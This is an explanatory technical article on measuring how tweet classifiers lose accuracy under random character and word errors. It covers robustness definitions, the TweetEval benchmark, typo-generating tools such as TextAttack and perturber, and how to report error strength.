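# Measuring how tweet classifiers lose accuracy under random character and word errors

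## What the test measures and why tweets are a special case

A tweet classifier is a program that takes the text of a post on Twitter (now X) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". People mistype when they post, so it is useful to know how many errors a classifier can handle. One way to test this is to take tweets whose correct labels are known, use a program to add increasing numbers of random errors, and record the share of tweets the classifier still labels correctly at each step.

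*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) includes the example tweet "Leaving whilst its dark is fun. #not", labelled "ironic". Suppose a classifier returns that label. The test program swaps two letters in "dark" to make "drak", then drops a letter from "Leaving", and the classifier still returns "ironic" after each error. The program then swaps two letters in the hashtag to make "#nto", and the label changes to "not ironic", though most readers would still get the joke. The label depended on the hashtag, so one error would have been enough if the program had happened to change the hashtag first. Because the result for a single tweet is mostly luck, the test is informative only over hundreds or thousands of tweets.

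A perturbation is a change made to a text to test a classifier. Its strength is the share of the text to change, such as 5% of the characters or 10% of the words. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on the tweets as collected, and a robustness curve plots accuracy against perturbation strength. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 3,000 tweets, with character deletions, substitutions and insertions at 5, 10 and 15% and word deletions at 10, 20 and 30%.

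### How a tweet classifier works

Sentiment analysis is the most familiar task. Other classifiers detect hate speech, identify stance (whether the author is for or against a target such as a politician), or sort tweets by their relevance to a crisis. *CXP949 at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (2020), for instance, describes a system that picks out informative tweets about COVID-19. The paper gives three reasons to expect misspellings in such data: Twitter's informality, its character limit, and users' habit of altering words to show emotion.

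All of these classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, trained a classifier to sort 1.68 million tweets by US senators into those that raise a policy problem, those that offer a solution, and the rest. Two political scientists independently labelled 4,203 tweets and agreed on about 89% of them. Losses in data handling left 3,966, of which the team set aside 499 for the final test and used the others for training. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The classifier had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.8 in cross-validation, averaged over the three labels in proportion to their frequency. One expert scored against the other reached about 0.90 on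 the same measure. A robustness curve therefore starts below a perfect score, and part of the gap comes from tweets on which experts disagree.

A few thousand labels are enough because the model has already learned much from unlabelled text. BERTweet, which Melnyk and colleagues used, was first trained on roughly 850 million English tweets. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) describes adapting it to stance detection with 736 labelled messages. This adaptation, called fine-tuning, adds a small output layer that produces one score per label, then trains the whole model on the labelled examples.

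Models of this family process text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while a word missing from the vocabulary is split into several shorter pieces, called subwords. In *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), for example, "robustness" becomes "robust" and "ness", but the misspelling "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which has much to do with the meaning of "inspire".

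### Two kinds of robustness, and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, worked on photographs, but their definitions carry over to text. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input and *y* its correct label, with the pairs drawn from a distribution *D*. Let *C* be a set of corruptions, each with its own probability. Corruption robustness is

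$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

The test measures how often a classifier labels a random input correctly after a randomly drawn corruption is applied to it. A robustness curve for tweets plots this accuracy at each corruption strength, and at strength zero it equals the clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the probabilities in *C* to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. A tester who writes a typo program sets those probabilities by hand, usually without knowing the true frequencies.

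Perturbation robustness leaves the correct label out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\,\big]$$

This is the probability that the prediction stays the same, right or wrong, when a small change ε drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$ alters the input. One minus this probability is the flip rate, the share of tweets whose predicted label changes. The comparison does not use *y*, so a tester can measure the flip rate on unlabelled tweets.

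The loss in accuracy and the flip rate can differ a good deal. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 tweets right, and perturbation then changes 100 predictions: 60 from right to wrong, 20 from wrong to right, and 20 from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls four points, from 80% to 76%, while the flip rate is 10%. Accuracy changes only when predictions change, so the change in accuracy is never larger than the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the flip rate for large language models that had to decide which of two people, if either, a passage supports. In one case, a model answered "neither" for the clean passage but named one of the two people after a program put typos into about half the words. The researchers compared each model's answers with its own answers to the clean passages, and they note that this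 measures stability, not correctness.

Corruption robustness also assumes that *y* is still the correct label after the edit. A stray letter usually leaves the label correct, but a missing word can change it. Deleting "#not" from the tweet about leaving in the dark removes the irony, so a changed prediction is not an error. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, hold that testers should check word-level edits for this problem and either discard the altered texts whose label no longer fits or correct the label.

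Both definitions are averages over chance. Research on adversarial examples asks about the worst case instead, which Hendrycks and Dietterich write as the minimum of $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta)=y)$ over all changes δ smaller than some budget. Taken literally, that formula picks one δ for every input at once. The more usual adversary picks a fresh change for each input, and for text, where nobody can add a number to a letter, the quantity is better written as

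$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big]$$

Here *B(x)* is the set of all versions of the tweet within the permitted number of edits, and the term in brackets is 1 only if the classifier gets all of them right. A classifier can do well on average and badly on this measure, because one misclassified version among thousands sets the term to 0.

Sun and colleagues measured the difference by testing the language model BERT on sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy was 92.9% without typos. One typo lowered it to 69.0% when placed in the word with the most influence on the classifier's loss, 86.1% in a randomly chosen word, and 91.7% in the least influential word. Even the drop to 86.1% overstates the effect of random typos, because only the word was chosen at random. The procedure then tried possible typos on the classifier and stopped as soon as one changed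 the prediction. With ten typos, accuracy in the "random" condition fell to 39.3%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Typos chosen without consulting the classifier would be unlikely to have that effect. A perturbation is strictly random only if its place and content are both drawn without consulting the classifier, and one chosen because it makes a particular classifier fail is adversarial, even if the results label it random.

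Moradi and Samwald defend testing with random errors, arguing that worst cases are infrequent in ordinary use and that most methods of finding them need access to the model's internals. This argument is persuasive for sentiment or crisis tweets but less so for hate speech, where some users misspell words on purpose to get past moderation. Someone who writes "ki11" for "kill" has changed the word that matters without consulting a classifier.

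### What sets tweets apart

*How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* (Baldwin, Cook and colleagues, 2013) reports an average of about 12 words per tweet, when the limit was 140 characters, compared with 148 per blog post. One ruined word is a twelfth of such a tweet, and the tweet may have no other word that carries the same information. Short texts also make strength a coarse setting, because 10% of 12 words is 1.2 words and a program can only misspell whole words.

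Tweets also contain features that ordinary prose lacks, such as hashtags, mentions of other users, links and emoji. Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*, class these as non-standard content but warn against treating all such content as harmful. They distinguish noise that interferes with a task from noise that carries meaning the task needs, and the same feature can be either, depending on the task. The spelling "Nooow!", for example, is irregular but also expresses feeling. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, objects that this distinction overlooks spellings that are part of how a particular group writes, which are not defects even when a model handles them badly. On either view, adding random errors to a tweet can delete meaningful information as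 well as obscure it.

Tweets are irregular even before a test adds errors. Baldwin and colleagues compared samples of English tweets from 2011 and 2012 with a standard spelling dictionary. It lacked 24.6% of the words in one sample and 24.0% in the other, against 16.9% for the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly edited English. Ryu and colleagues still relied on these figures in 2026. Not all the unlisted words are misspelled. Most of those in edited text are proper names, and tweets are full of names too, so the gap of seven or eight percentage points is a better rough guide to what is peculiar to Twitter. Baldwin and colleagues had also removed links, mentions and any hashtags that were not part of a sentence, all of which a classifier receives if it is given raw tweets. Removing them lowered the Twitter figure by about a third.

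At the left end of a robustness curve, where no noise has been added, tweets already contain natural noise, the irregular forms that people wrote themselves. The clean accuracy therefore already includes any harm those forms do. Suppose one word in ten is misspelled at the start and a program misspells a random tenth of all words. About 19% of the words are then wrong, but the curve plots this result at 10%. Newspaper text starts with almost no misspellings, so the same setting would leave a smaller share of its words wrong. A classifier trained on tweets has also learned from irregular spellings, unlike one trained on edited text.

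### TweetEval, the usual source of labelled tweets

Most testers use tweets that other people have labeled. TweetEval, the benchmark that Barbieri and colleagues assembled, puts seven English classification tasks into one format with fixed training, validation and test sets. The tweets come from SemEval, a series of public competitions in language processing.

| Task | Labels | Test tweets | Words and symbols per tweet | Subwords per tweet | Clean score |
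|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji prediction | 20 | 50,000 | 14.3 | 22.4 | 31.4 |
| Emotion | 4 | 1,421 | 19.2 | 27.2 | 78.5 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 2,970 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| Irony | 2 | 784 | 17.9 | 26.1 | 61.7 |
| Offensive language | 2 | 860 | 28.4 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 11,906 | 18.9 | 26.7 | 72.6 |
| Stance | 3 | 1,249 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 69.3 |

The subword counts come from the standard tokenizer of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, and the scores come from a RoBERTa model trained further on 60 million tweets. Most of the scores are macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the labels with equal weight. Irony, sentiment and stance are each scored with the measure from their original competition, and none of those measures is plain accuracy either.

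On hate speech, the same model scored 77.8 on the validation tweets but 52.3 on the test tweets, with no typos added to either set. Barbieri and colleagues attribute the drop to the two sets coming from different periods with different topics. Random guessing between two labels gives a macro-F1 near 50 unless one label is rare, so the model has little performance left on this test set for random errors to reduce.

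TweetEval also changes the raw tweets slightly, by anonymising mentions and removing links, but it leaves the spelling alone. Many people download the data from Hugging Face's *tweet eval* page, where the tweets include "Saturdayzzz w/ Lionel Richie", "Took a lil trip" and many posts that break off mid-word. That copy lists 12,284 test tweets for sentiment, while the paper lists 11,906, so it matters which version a tester used.

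TweetEval's successor, *SuperTweetEval* (2023), has finer labels, such as 19 topics and hate speech divided by its target, but it has not replaced the original. Cardiff NLP, one of the groups behind both, lists about 52,800 downloads for TweetEval and 2,650 for SuperTweetEval on its *TweetNLP* page. Researchers have also begun to use TweetEval on large language models, according to *Model in Distress* (2026).

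### What a tester has to settle

With a classifier and a set of labelled tweets in hand, these questions remain:

- Which errors should the program make, may it touch hashtags and mentions, and does the correct label survive the edits?
- In what unit does the strength count, and how much of each tweet really changed?
- How many tweets and how many random draws does it take before a dip in the curve is more than luck?
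- If two classifiers' curves cross, which of them is the more robust?
- Why does accuracy fall: because the information has gone, or because the tokenizer no longer produces pieces that the model can use?
- Synthetic noise comes from a program and natural noise from people. How much does a curve drawn with one predict about the other?

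## Choosing the character and word errors

A program that adds random errors picks a random place in the tweet, makes a small edit there, and repeats until it has made enough edits. The usual edits are versions of eleven operations, six on characters and five on words. The operations differ in how closely they resemble real mistakes and in how often they change what the tweet means.

### Errors in characters

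Each operation begins by picking a word at random.

- Random substitution: pick a letter and replace it with another letter from anywhere in the alphabet.
- Neighbouring-key substitution: pick a letter and replace it with one from a key beside it.
- Deletion: pick a letter and remove it.
- Insertion: pick a position and add a letter there, either any letter or one from a nearby key.
- Repetition: pick a letter and type it twice.
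- Swap: pick two adjacent letters and exchange them.

Most character errors imitate typing slips. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes substitutions to hitting the next key, insertions to hitting two keys at once, deletions to missing a key, and swaps to the two hands falling out of step. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) includes repetition, which imitates hitting a key twice. On Twitter, though, a repeated letter is often deliberate, as in "soooo". Random substitution is a poor imitation of real typing, because someone aiming for "a" rarely hits "p". But it needs no keyboard map, so two testers can easily do it the same way.

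Zhao and colleagues tried to make typos more realistic with a program called MulTypo. It never edits the first letter of a word, it picks long words more often than short ones, and it replaces a letter only with the one directly to its left or right on the keyboard. It swaps two neighboring letters only if different hands type them, so the only swap it can make in "train" gives "trian". English readers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo errors natural, against 4.8 out of 15 with errors from a simpler program that ignores the keyboard.

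That result may not carry over to tweets. Readers were told to think of a physical keyboard, and the rule about left and right neighbours is based on a 1964 study of typing. Many people tweet with their thumbs on a phone, where it is also easy to hit the key above or below. Phones also correct spelling automatically, which can turn a misspelling into a correctly spelled wrong word, and none of the six operations imitates that.

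### Errors in words

- Deletion: pick a word and remove it.
- Swap: pick two neighbouring words and exchange them.
- Random replacement: pick a word and replace it with any word from a vocabulary.
- Synonym replacement: pick a word and replace it with one that a thesaurus lists under the same meaning.
- Insertion: pick a gap and add a word there, which may be a random word, a common word such as "is", or a copy of the word before.

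People leave out words when they type fast, and they also type words twice, so deletion and repetition resemble real mistakes. Random replacement resembles few real mistakes, because the wrong words that autocorrect and dictation produce usually look or sound like the right ones, such as "there" for "their". Swaps of neighbouring words are also hard to match with a common mistake. Moradi and Samwald reorder words for a different reason, to find out whether a classifier uses word order at all or only the presence of certain words.

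Replacing words with synonyms tests whether the classifier depends on one particular wording, not how it handles errors. A thesaurus synonym also often has the wrong sense for the context. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, give the example of a film review that praises "a fabric of complex ideas". When "cloth" replaced "fabric", ChatGPT's answer changed from positive to neutral, which is hard to call a mistake by the classifier because the replacement ruins the metaphor.

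### One tweet through every operation

Consider this invented tweet, which a sentiment data set would label "positive":

> @northline the train was not late today 🙂 #commute t.co/x7Kq

The table applies each operation to the six ordinary words and leaves the rest of the tweet alone.

| Operation | Result | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | the trvin was not late today | Readable |
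| Random substitution, in "not" | the train was now late today | Opposite meaning |
| Neighbouring-key substitution | the train was not late tosay | Readable |
| Character deletion | the train was not lte today | Readable |
| Character insertion | the traikn was not late today | Readable |
| Character repetition | the train was not latte today | Readable, though "latte" is a word |
| Character swap | the trian was not late today | Readable |
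| Word deletion, of "today" | the train was not late | Almost the same meaning |
| Word deletion, of "not" | the train was late today | Opposite meaning |
| Word swap | the train was late not today | Unclear |
| Random word replacement | the train was not purple today | The point of the tweet is gone |
| Synonym replacement | the coach was not late today | Fluent, but a different vehicle |
| Word insertion, of "only" | the train was not only late today | Opposite meaning |

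"Coach" appears because it is a synonym of the verb "to train", and a program that ignores parts of speech will accept it.

Deleting "not" matters most. It turns the tweet into a complaint and makes the smiling emoji look sarcastic, but the stored label is still "positive", so the test counts the correct answer, "negative", as an error. If one tweet in ten depends on a negation for its label, and the program deletes a tenth of all words, about 1% of the labels become wrong, and even a perfect classifier would lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

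Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare altered texts with the originals. The first group of texts had character errors, repeated words, or changes to the number or tense of a verb. Participants found 94% of these understandable and unchanged in meaning. The second group had deleted words, synonyms, reordered words, or an added or removed negation. Only 39% of these still made sense and fitted their label, 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. The 39% covers all four edits together, not deletion alone, but it is low enough that it isn't safe to assume labels survive automatic word deletion.

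One remedy is to check the altered tweets by hand. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute for each text, so they stopped at 200 per data set. At that speed, 2,000 tweets take about 33 hours, and the tester has to repeat the work at every strength. A faster remedy is to forbid edits to "not", "never", "no" and similar words. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a program with an edit that removes common function words but keeps negations.

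Protecting negations from random errors is the better default for sentiment. People do sometimes leave out "not" or type "now" instead, but these errors can change a tweet's meaning so that its original label no longer fits the text. A classifier could then get that label only by guessing from other clues, such as the emoji, so scoring it against the label would be unfair. A tester who wants to study lost negations can do so separately with new labels.

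### Hashtags, mentions, links and emoji

The example tweet has 51 characters, not counting spaces, and 23 of them are in its six ordinary words. If a program picks characters to edit with equal probability, more than half of its edits fall in the mention, the emoji, the hashtag or the link.

The decision is easiest for links, which can be left unedited. People paste them or an app adds them, so they rarely contain typing errors, and many classifiers never receive them because a cleaning program removes them first. Putting errors in links leaves fewer for the rest of the tweet and tests nothing. Mentions are similar, because apps offer to complete the name and TweetEval anonymises it. Stance detection can be an exception, because a politician's name may be evidence of the stance.

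People don't misspell emoji either, so replacing 🙂 with "k" doesn't imitate a typo, and it removes what may be the clearest sign of feeling in the tweet. Many emoji are encoded as several characters, so deleting one character can leave a different emoji. To measure how much the classifier relies on emoji, it is better to delete them whole. Tran's program offers a milder edit that converts emoji to text emoticons such as ":)", which many people type anyway.

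It is harder to decide whether to protect hashtags from errors, because people type them and a hashtag can decide the label, as "#not" did in the irony example. Protecting hashtags makes the test too easy if real users misspell them. But if they are left unprotected, the test mixes the classifier's ability to handle typos with its dependence on hashtags. The tester can separate the two by running the test once with hashtags protected and once without. The "#" should stay in both runs, because without it the hashtag becomes an ordinary word.

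If a tester does not make these choices, the software's defaults apply. When TextAttack, an open-source library for altering text, divides a text into words, it removes the "@" and "#", leaves out emoji, and splits links at the punctuation. It divides the example tweet into eleven words, three of which are pieces of the link. It can therefore edit letters in the mention, hashtag and link, but not the emoji.

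### Which letters and words to spare

Zhao and colleagues leave the first letter alone because studies of typing found few errors there. Moradi and Samwald spare both the first and last letters when they delete or insert letters. Changing the first letter also often makes a different word. For example, "late" can become "date", "rate" or "hate", and "hate" is a particular problem when testing hate-speech detection. If the program divides tweets at spaces, sparing the first character also keeps every "#" and "@" in place. But first-letter errors do happen, and a tester who wants purely random errors has no reason to exclude them. Ryu and colleagues allow them, as in "ghe" for "the".

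Short words raise a similar problem, since one edit can make them unrecognizable or turn them into other words. Ryu and colleagues leave words of one or two letters unchanged, while nlpaug, another library, by default makes random character errors only in words of at least four letters. With a four-letter minimum, only "train", "late" and "today" can change in the example tweet, so "not" can't become "now". But the test also can't produce "teh", a misspelling of "the" that people do type.

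Many programs also spare stop words, very common words such as "the" and "is". Desai and colleagues do this on the grounds that stop words add little to the meaning and most models give them little weight. TextAttack's ready-made recipes for character errors spare them too. Sparing stop words makes the test harsher than it looks. Half of the six ordinary words in the example are stop words, so an error in a random word hits "train", "late" or "today" 50% of the time. The figure is 55% with MulTypo's preference for long words, and 100% if stop words are spared. Two curves can therefore differ even if the programs misspell the same number of words.

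Many lists of stop words contain "not", and leaving the words on such a list unchanged also protects negations. TextAttack takes its list from NLTK, a separate language toolkit, so the tester should check which words that list contains.

The choice of alphabet matters more for tweets than for ordinary prose. nlpaug's random errors can draw on symbols that include "@" and "#", so "train" could become "#rain", a new hashtag on a different subject. Capital letters can also produce odd results. Ouyang and colleagues, who used TextAttack's character edits on reviews, show "short" becoming "shoAt", an unlikely slip because it also needs the shift key. TextFlint avoids this by replacing capitals with capitals, small letters with small letters and digits with digits. That rule is sensible for tweets, with symbols left out unless the tester wants to study deliberate spellings such as "l@te".

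### Before or after the text cleaning

Many classifiers receive tweets that another program has already cleaned. NLTK's tweet tokenizer can remove mentions and shorten any run of three or more identical characters to three. NLPretext, a library for preparing text, can replace an emoji with a name such as ":grinning_face:".

The test should normally add errors to the raw tweet, because people make their mistakes before the tweet is cleaned. Adding errors after cleaning can produce ones that no user could cause, such as a misspelling of "grinning" in the name of an emoji, or "@usre" in place of the placeholder "@user".

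Whether errors are added before or after cleaning also changes how much damage they do. If the cleaning shortens repeated letters, "laaaaate" and "laaate" reach the classifier as the same word. But an error that removes the "@" from "@northline" stops the cleaning program from recognising a mention, so the classifier receives a name it would not normally see. A test of the whole system should include these effects. A tester interested only in the classifier can add the errors after cleaning, as long as the placeholders are protected from edits.

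With published data, the tester may have no choice but to perturb text that has already been cleaned. TweetEval's tweets, for example, have already lost their links and the names in their mentions. Desai and colleagues worked with reviews and encyclopedia entries, and first removed all punctuation except the marks that end sentences. Doing the same to tweets would remove every "#" and "@" and break up emoticons such as ":-)".

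### TextAttack and the trouble with "typo"

TextAttack, the older of the two main tools discussed here, was originally built to search for adversarial perturbations. To make random ones, the tester needs its augmenters, which edit a text without using a classifier. TextAttack's *Augmenter Class* changes 10% of the words by default, with a minimum of one word.

The library has a ready-made recipe for character errors, which mixes swaps, random substitutions, deletions and insertions. Another recipe, borrowed from a method for producing extra training data, makes word errors by deleting words, swapping them, replacing them with synonyms and inserting synonyms. Keyboard errors are available as a separate edit. Some of the code uses Python's own random number generator, while the random-substitution edit uses the one in NumPy, a mathematics library. To reproduce the same errors later, a tester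 has to set the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence, for each generator.

A larger obstacle to reproducing a test is that the word "typo" has no agreed meaning:

| Source | Edits that count as typos | Words spared | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, using TextAttack's edits | Random substitution, insertion, deletion, swap | Depends on the settings | Open to substitution |
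| Ryu and colleagues | Neighbouring-key substitution, deletion, swap | Under three letters | Open to edits |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neighbouring-key substitution, insertion, deletion, swap across hands | Single letters and number words | Never edited |

Even for a single type of edit, such as substitution, the number of possible misspellings depends on how the replacement letter is chosen. Random substitution with lowercase letters can turn "late" into 100 different strings. TextAttack's keyboard edit, which counts keys in the rows above and below as neighbours, can produce 19. MulTypo's keyboard substitution can produce five: "lste", "lare", "laye", "latw" and "latr".

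Two programs can also produce different typos from the same code. LangCheck, a library for evaluating text, runs nlpaug's code to add keyboard typos. nlpaug itself changes 30% of the characters in each word it selects and allows symbols and digits, while LangCheck lowers the rate to 10% and allows neither. If a paper says only "we added keyboard typos with nlpaug", readers can't tell which of these settings it used.

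It is not yet clear how much these differences matter for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with the simpler program on one language model. The simpler typos did significantly more harm in reading comprehension and mathematics, but the difference was small and not significant in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the task most like classifying a tweet. None of the tasks used tweets, so the choice may still matter for tweet classifiers.

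### perturber and standard definitions

IBM Research's perturber, a program that Tran describes, is meant to standardize the definitions. It contains 68 named perturbations in 11 families. The user supplies a text, the name of one perturbation, its settings and a seed, and gets the altered text back. Tran argues that researchers currently reimplement the same edits for every study, so results labeled "typos" may not be comparable. Two studies that use the same named edit with the same settings at least apply the same rules.

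The catalog was designed for prompts to large language models, and much of it, such as edits to the structure of data files, is irrelevant to tweets. The useful part includes "typos", which makes simple character errors, and "realistic_typos", which adds common misspellings, phonetic slips and missed spaces. Other edits drop apostrophes, stretch words for emphasis, join two words, or swap pairs such as "their" and "there". Swapping such pairs is closer to an autocorrect error than any random replacement is.

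The same input and seed always give the same output, except in rewrites that call a language model. Tran confirmed this with 20 repetitions at each of five seeds. But the default seed is zero and the program restarts its random sequence at every call, so a tester who forgets to change the seed will get the same altered tweet each time and may mistake this for a very stable result. The order of edits also affects the output. Capitalising "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

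Tran also used a language model to judge whether the edits preserve meaning. The model found the same meaning in 74% of pairs for the word-level family, which includes the typos, and in 15% for edits that change the content on purpose. The test used only six source texts, none chosen to represent Twitter, so these figures are a check that the method works but are only weak evidence about any particular edit. A tester still has to read a sample of the altered tweets.

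Standard names make two tests comparable, but only if other researchers adopt them. Even a precisely defined edit can look nothing like what people type. Because perturber concentrates on edits that should preserve meaning, its main catalog doesn't include randomly deleting content words, swapping neighbouring words or replacing words with random ones. For those edits, a tester still needs to use TextAttack or write a short program, and to document every rule it follows.

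## Setting the scale of strength

After choosing the edits, the tester must decide how many to make at each step of the curve. Papers usually state this strength as a percentage, but they differ in what it is a percentage of. A program's setting also often differs from the amount of text that changes.

### Units of strength

Testers use four units:

- **Share of characters.** *Noisy Text Data* (2020) describes replacing a set percentage of each text's characters with nearby keys.
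- **Share of words.** *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports results for typos in 10% of the words.
- **Fixed number of edits per text.** Dogan, Altun and colleagues (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, changed up to four words per tweet to mislead stance classifiers, and read a sample of the results to see whether they were still readable.
- **Share of texts.** Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, gave each text in one half of a training set a fixed chance of being perturbed.

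The effect of a fixed number of edits depends on the length of the text. In *Short Text Classification via Term Graph*, Pang (2020) added between one and eight random words to every test text. The texts averaged 6.5 words in one data set and 22.4 in another, so one added word lengthened a typical text by about 15% in the first and 4% in the second. Tweets vary in length by as much within a single data set.

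The share of texts is a poor unit for a robustness curve because the result is always a straight line. Let $A_0$ be the clean accuracy and $A_1$ the accuracy when every tweet is perturbed. If the program perturbs a randomly chosen share *s* of the tweets, the expected accuracy is

$$A(s) = (1-s)A_0 + sA_1$$

If a classifier is 80% accurate on clean tweets and 60% accurate when every tweet is perturbed, it is 74% accurate when 30% of the tweets are perturbed. Anyone who knows the two end points can calculate the accuracy for any other share without running a test. The share of tweets perturbed is still a useful unit for estimating the overall loss when only some incoming posts contain errors.

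Some descriptions of strength fit more than one unit. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) refers to "severe 20% character typos". Taken alone, the phrase could describe either of two very different tests, one that edits 20% of the characters or one that puts a character typo in 20% of the words.

### Converting characters to words

Suppose a program edits each character with probability *p*, independently of the others. A word of *L* letters escapes only if every one of its letters does, which has probability $(1-p)^L$. The probability that the program hits the word at least once is therefore

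$$w = 1-(1-p)^L$$

The table applies this to five-letter words. Its last column gives the chance that a tweet of fifteen such words has no errors, $(1-p)^{75}$.

| Characters edited | Words hit | Words hit twice or more | Tweets with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.4% | 22% |
| 5% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | Almost none |

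Conversely, altering a fraction $w$ of words of length $L$ requires a character error rate of $p = 1-(1-w)^{1/L}$. Altering 10% of five-letter words requires editing only about 2.1% of the characters.

"10% noise" therefore means different things in different papers. In the fifteen-word tweet, changing 10% of characters misspells about six words, while changing 10% of words misspells one or two. If the figure refers to tweets, nine out of ten have no errors. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports tests of mental-health classifiers for Reddit posts with 5 to 25% of characters edited. Its mildest setting would alter 23% of five-letter words, more than twice the share in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, even though 5% looks milder.

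Even after the units are converted, two tests that misspell 41% of the words can differ in which words they misspell and in how hard those words are to recognise. A program that edits characters at random changes long words more often than short ones. If it edits 10% of characters, "not" has a 27% chance of at least one edit and "disappointing" has a 75% chance. A program that picks words with equal probability is equally likely to edit either. Character noise can also put several errors in one word, while most programs that set the noise level by the share of words make one edit in each word they pick.

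### Requested and realised edit rates

The realised edit rate is the share of characters or words that actually changed, and it can be lower or higher than the rate requested. Ryu and colleagues print a 25-word passage at their highest typo setting, 1.0, which selects every word. Nineteen words (76%) changed, and the other six were two-letter words, which the program protects. The average over all 3,822 passages was also 76%. At the 0.3 setting the average was 27%, but at 0.1 it was 12%, slightly more than requested.

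Protected tokens, which the error program leaves unchanged, matter more in tweets than in ordinary prose. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes typos that occur only in tokens with at least one changeable letter, which excludes numbers and most emoji. If a program also skips mentions, hashtags and links, only six of the ten items in the earlier tweet about the train are eligible. A setting of 50% then changes three items, or 30% of the tweet.

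Some random edits leave the text unchanged. A program that draws a replacement from all 26 letters returns the original letter about 4% of the time. Swapping the two middle letters of "soon" gives "soon" again, and in "soooo" three of the four possible swaps have no effect. A program can also edit the same word twice. Zhao and colleagues made a second edit less likely in MulTypo but didn't forbid it, so ten typos may misspell only nine words.

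Rounding causes the most trouble on short tweets. MulTypo multiplies the number of words by the requested rate and rounds to the nearest whole number. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, used it at 5, 10, 20 and 40% on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The same four settings would do this to a tweet of twelve words:

| Requested share of words | Before rounding | Typos made | Typos per word |
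|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1 | 8% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 | 8% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2 | 17% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 5 | 42% |

A curve for twelve-word tweets would be flat between 5% and 10%, and a reader might mistake this for robustness when the two settings are the same test. Requiring at least one edit per text, as TextAttack does, has a similar effect at low strengths.

The setting may need to be converted to a rate. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) multiplies a severity between 0 and 1 by a maximum probability to get the probability of corrupting a token. If that maximum is 0.3, a severity of 0.5 corrupts about 15% of the tokens. Later processing can also remove edits. Pang's classifiers use a fixed length of 20 words for English, and the film reviews in one of the English data sets average 19 words. If the random words are added at the end of a review, cutting it to 20 words removes most of them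 before they reach the classifier.

A paper should report the realised rate beside the requested one and plot accuracy against the realised rate. Reporting the share of unchanged tweets also helps, since an average of 5% can mean one typo in every twenty-word tweet or two typos in half of them. The tester should measure the changes in the text that reaches the classifier, after any cleaning and truncation.

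When an edit adds or removes a word, the tester has to align the two versions before counting the differences. If the program deletes "the" from "the train was not late today", every later word moves up one place, and a comparison by position gives six differences. Aligning the versions first shows a single deletion.

A tester who writes the program can avoid the rounding problem by having it decide independently whether to edit each word. At a 5% rate, about 54% of twelve-word tweets then receive no typo, but the share of words edited across the test set is close to 5%. The tester can also raise the probability in advance to account for protected words. If 60% of the words are eligible and the target is 10% of all words, the program needs to edit each eligible word with probability 0.10/0.60, or about 17%.

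### Edit distance and token counts

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives an error strength between 0 and 1. This works for any mixture of edits, including deleted words, and doesn't depend on the settings of the program that made them.

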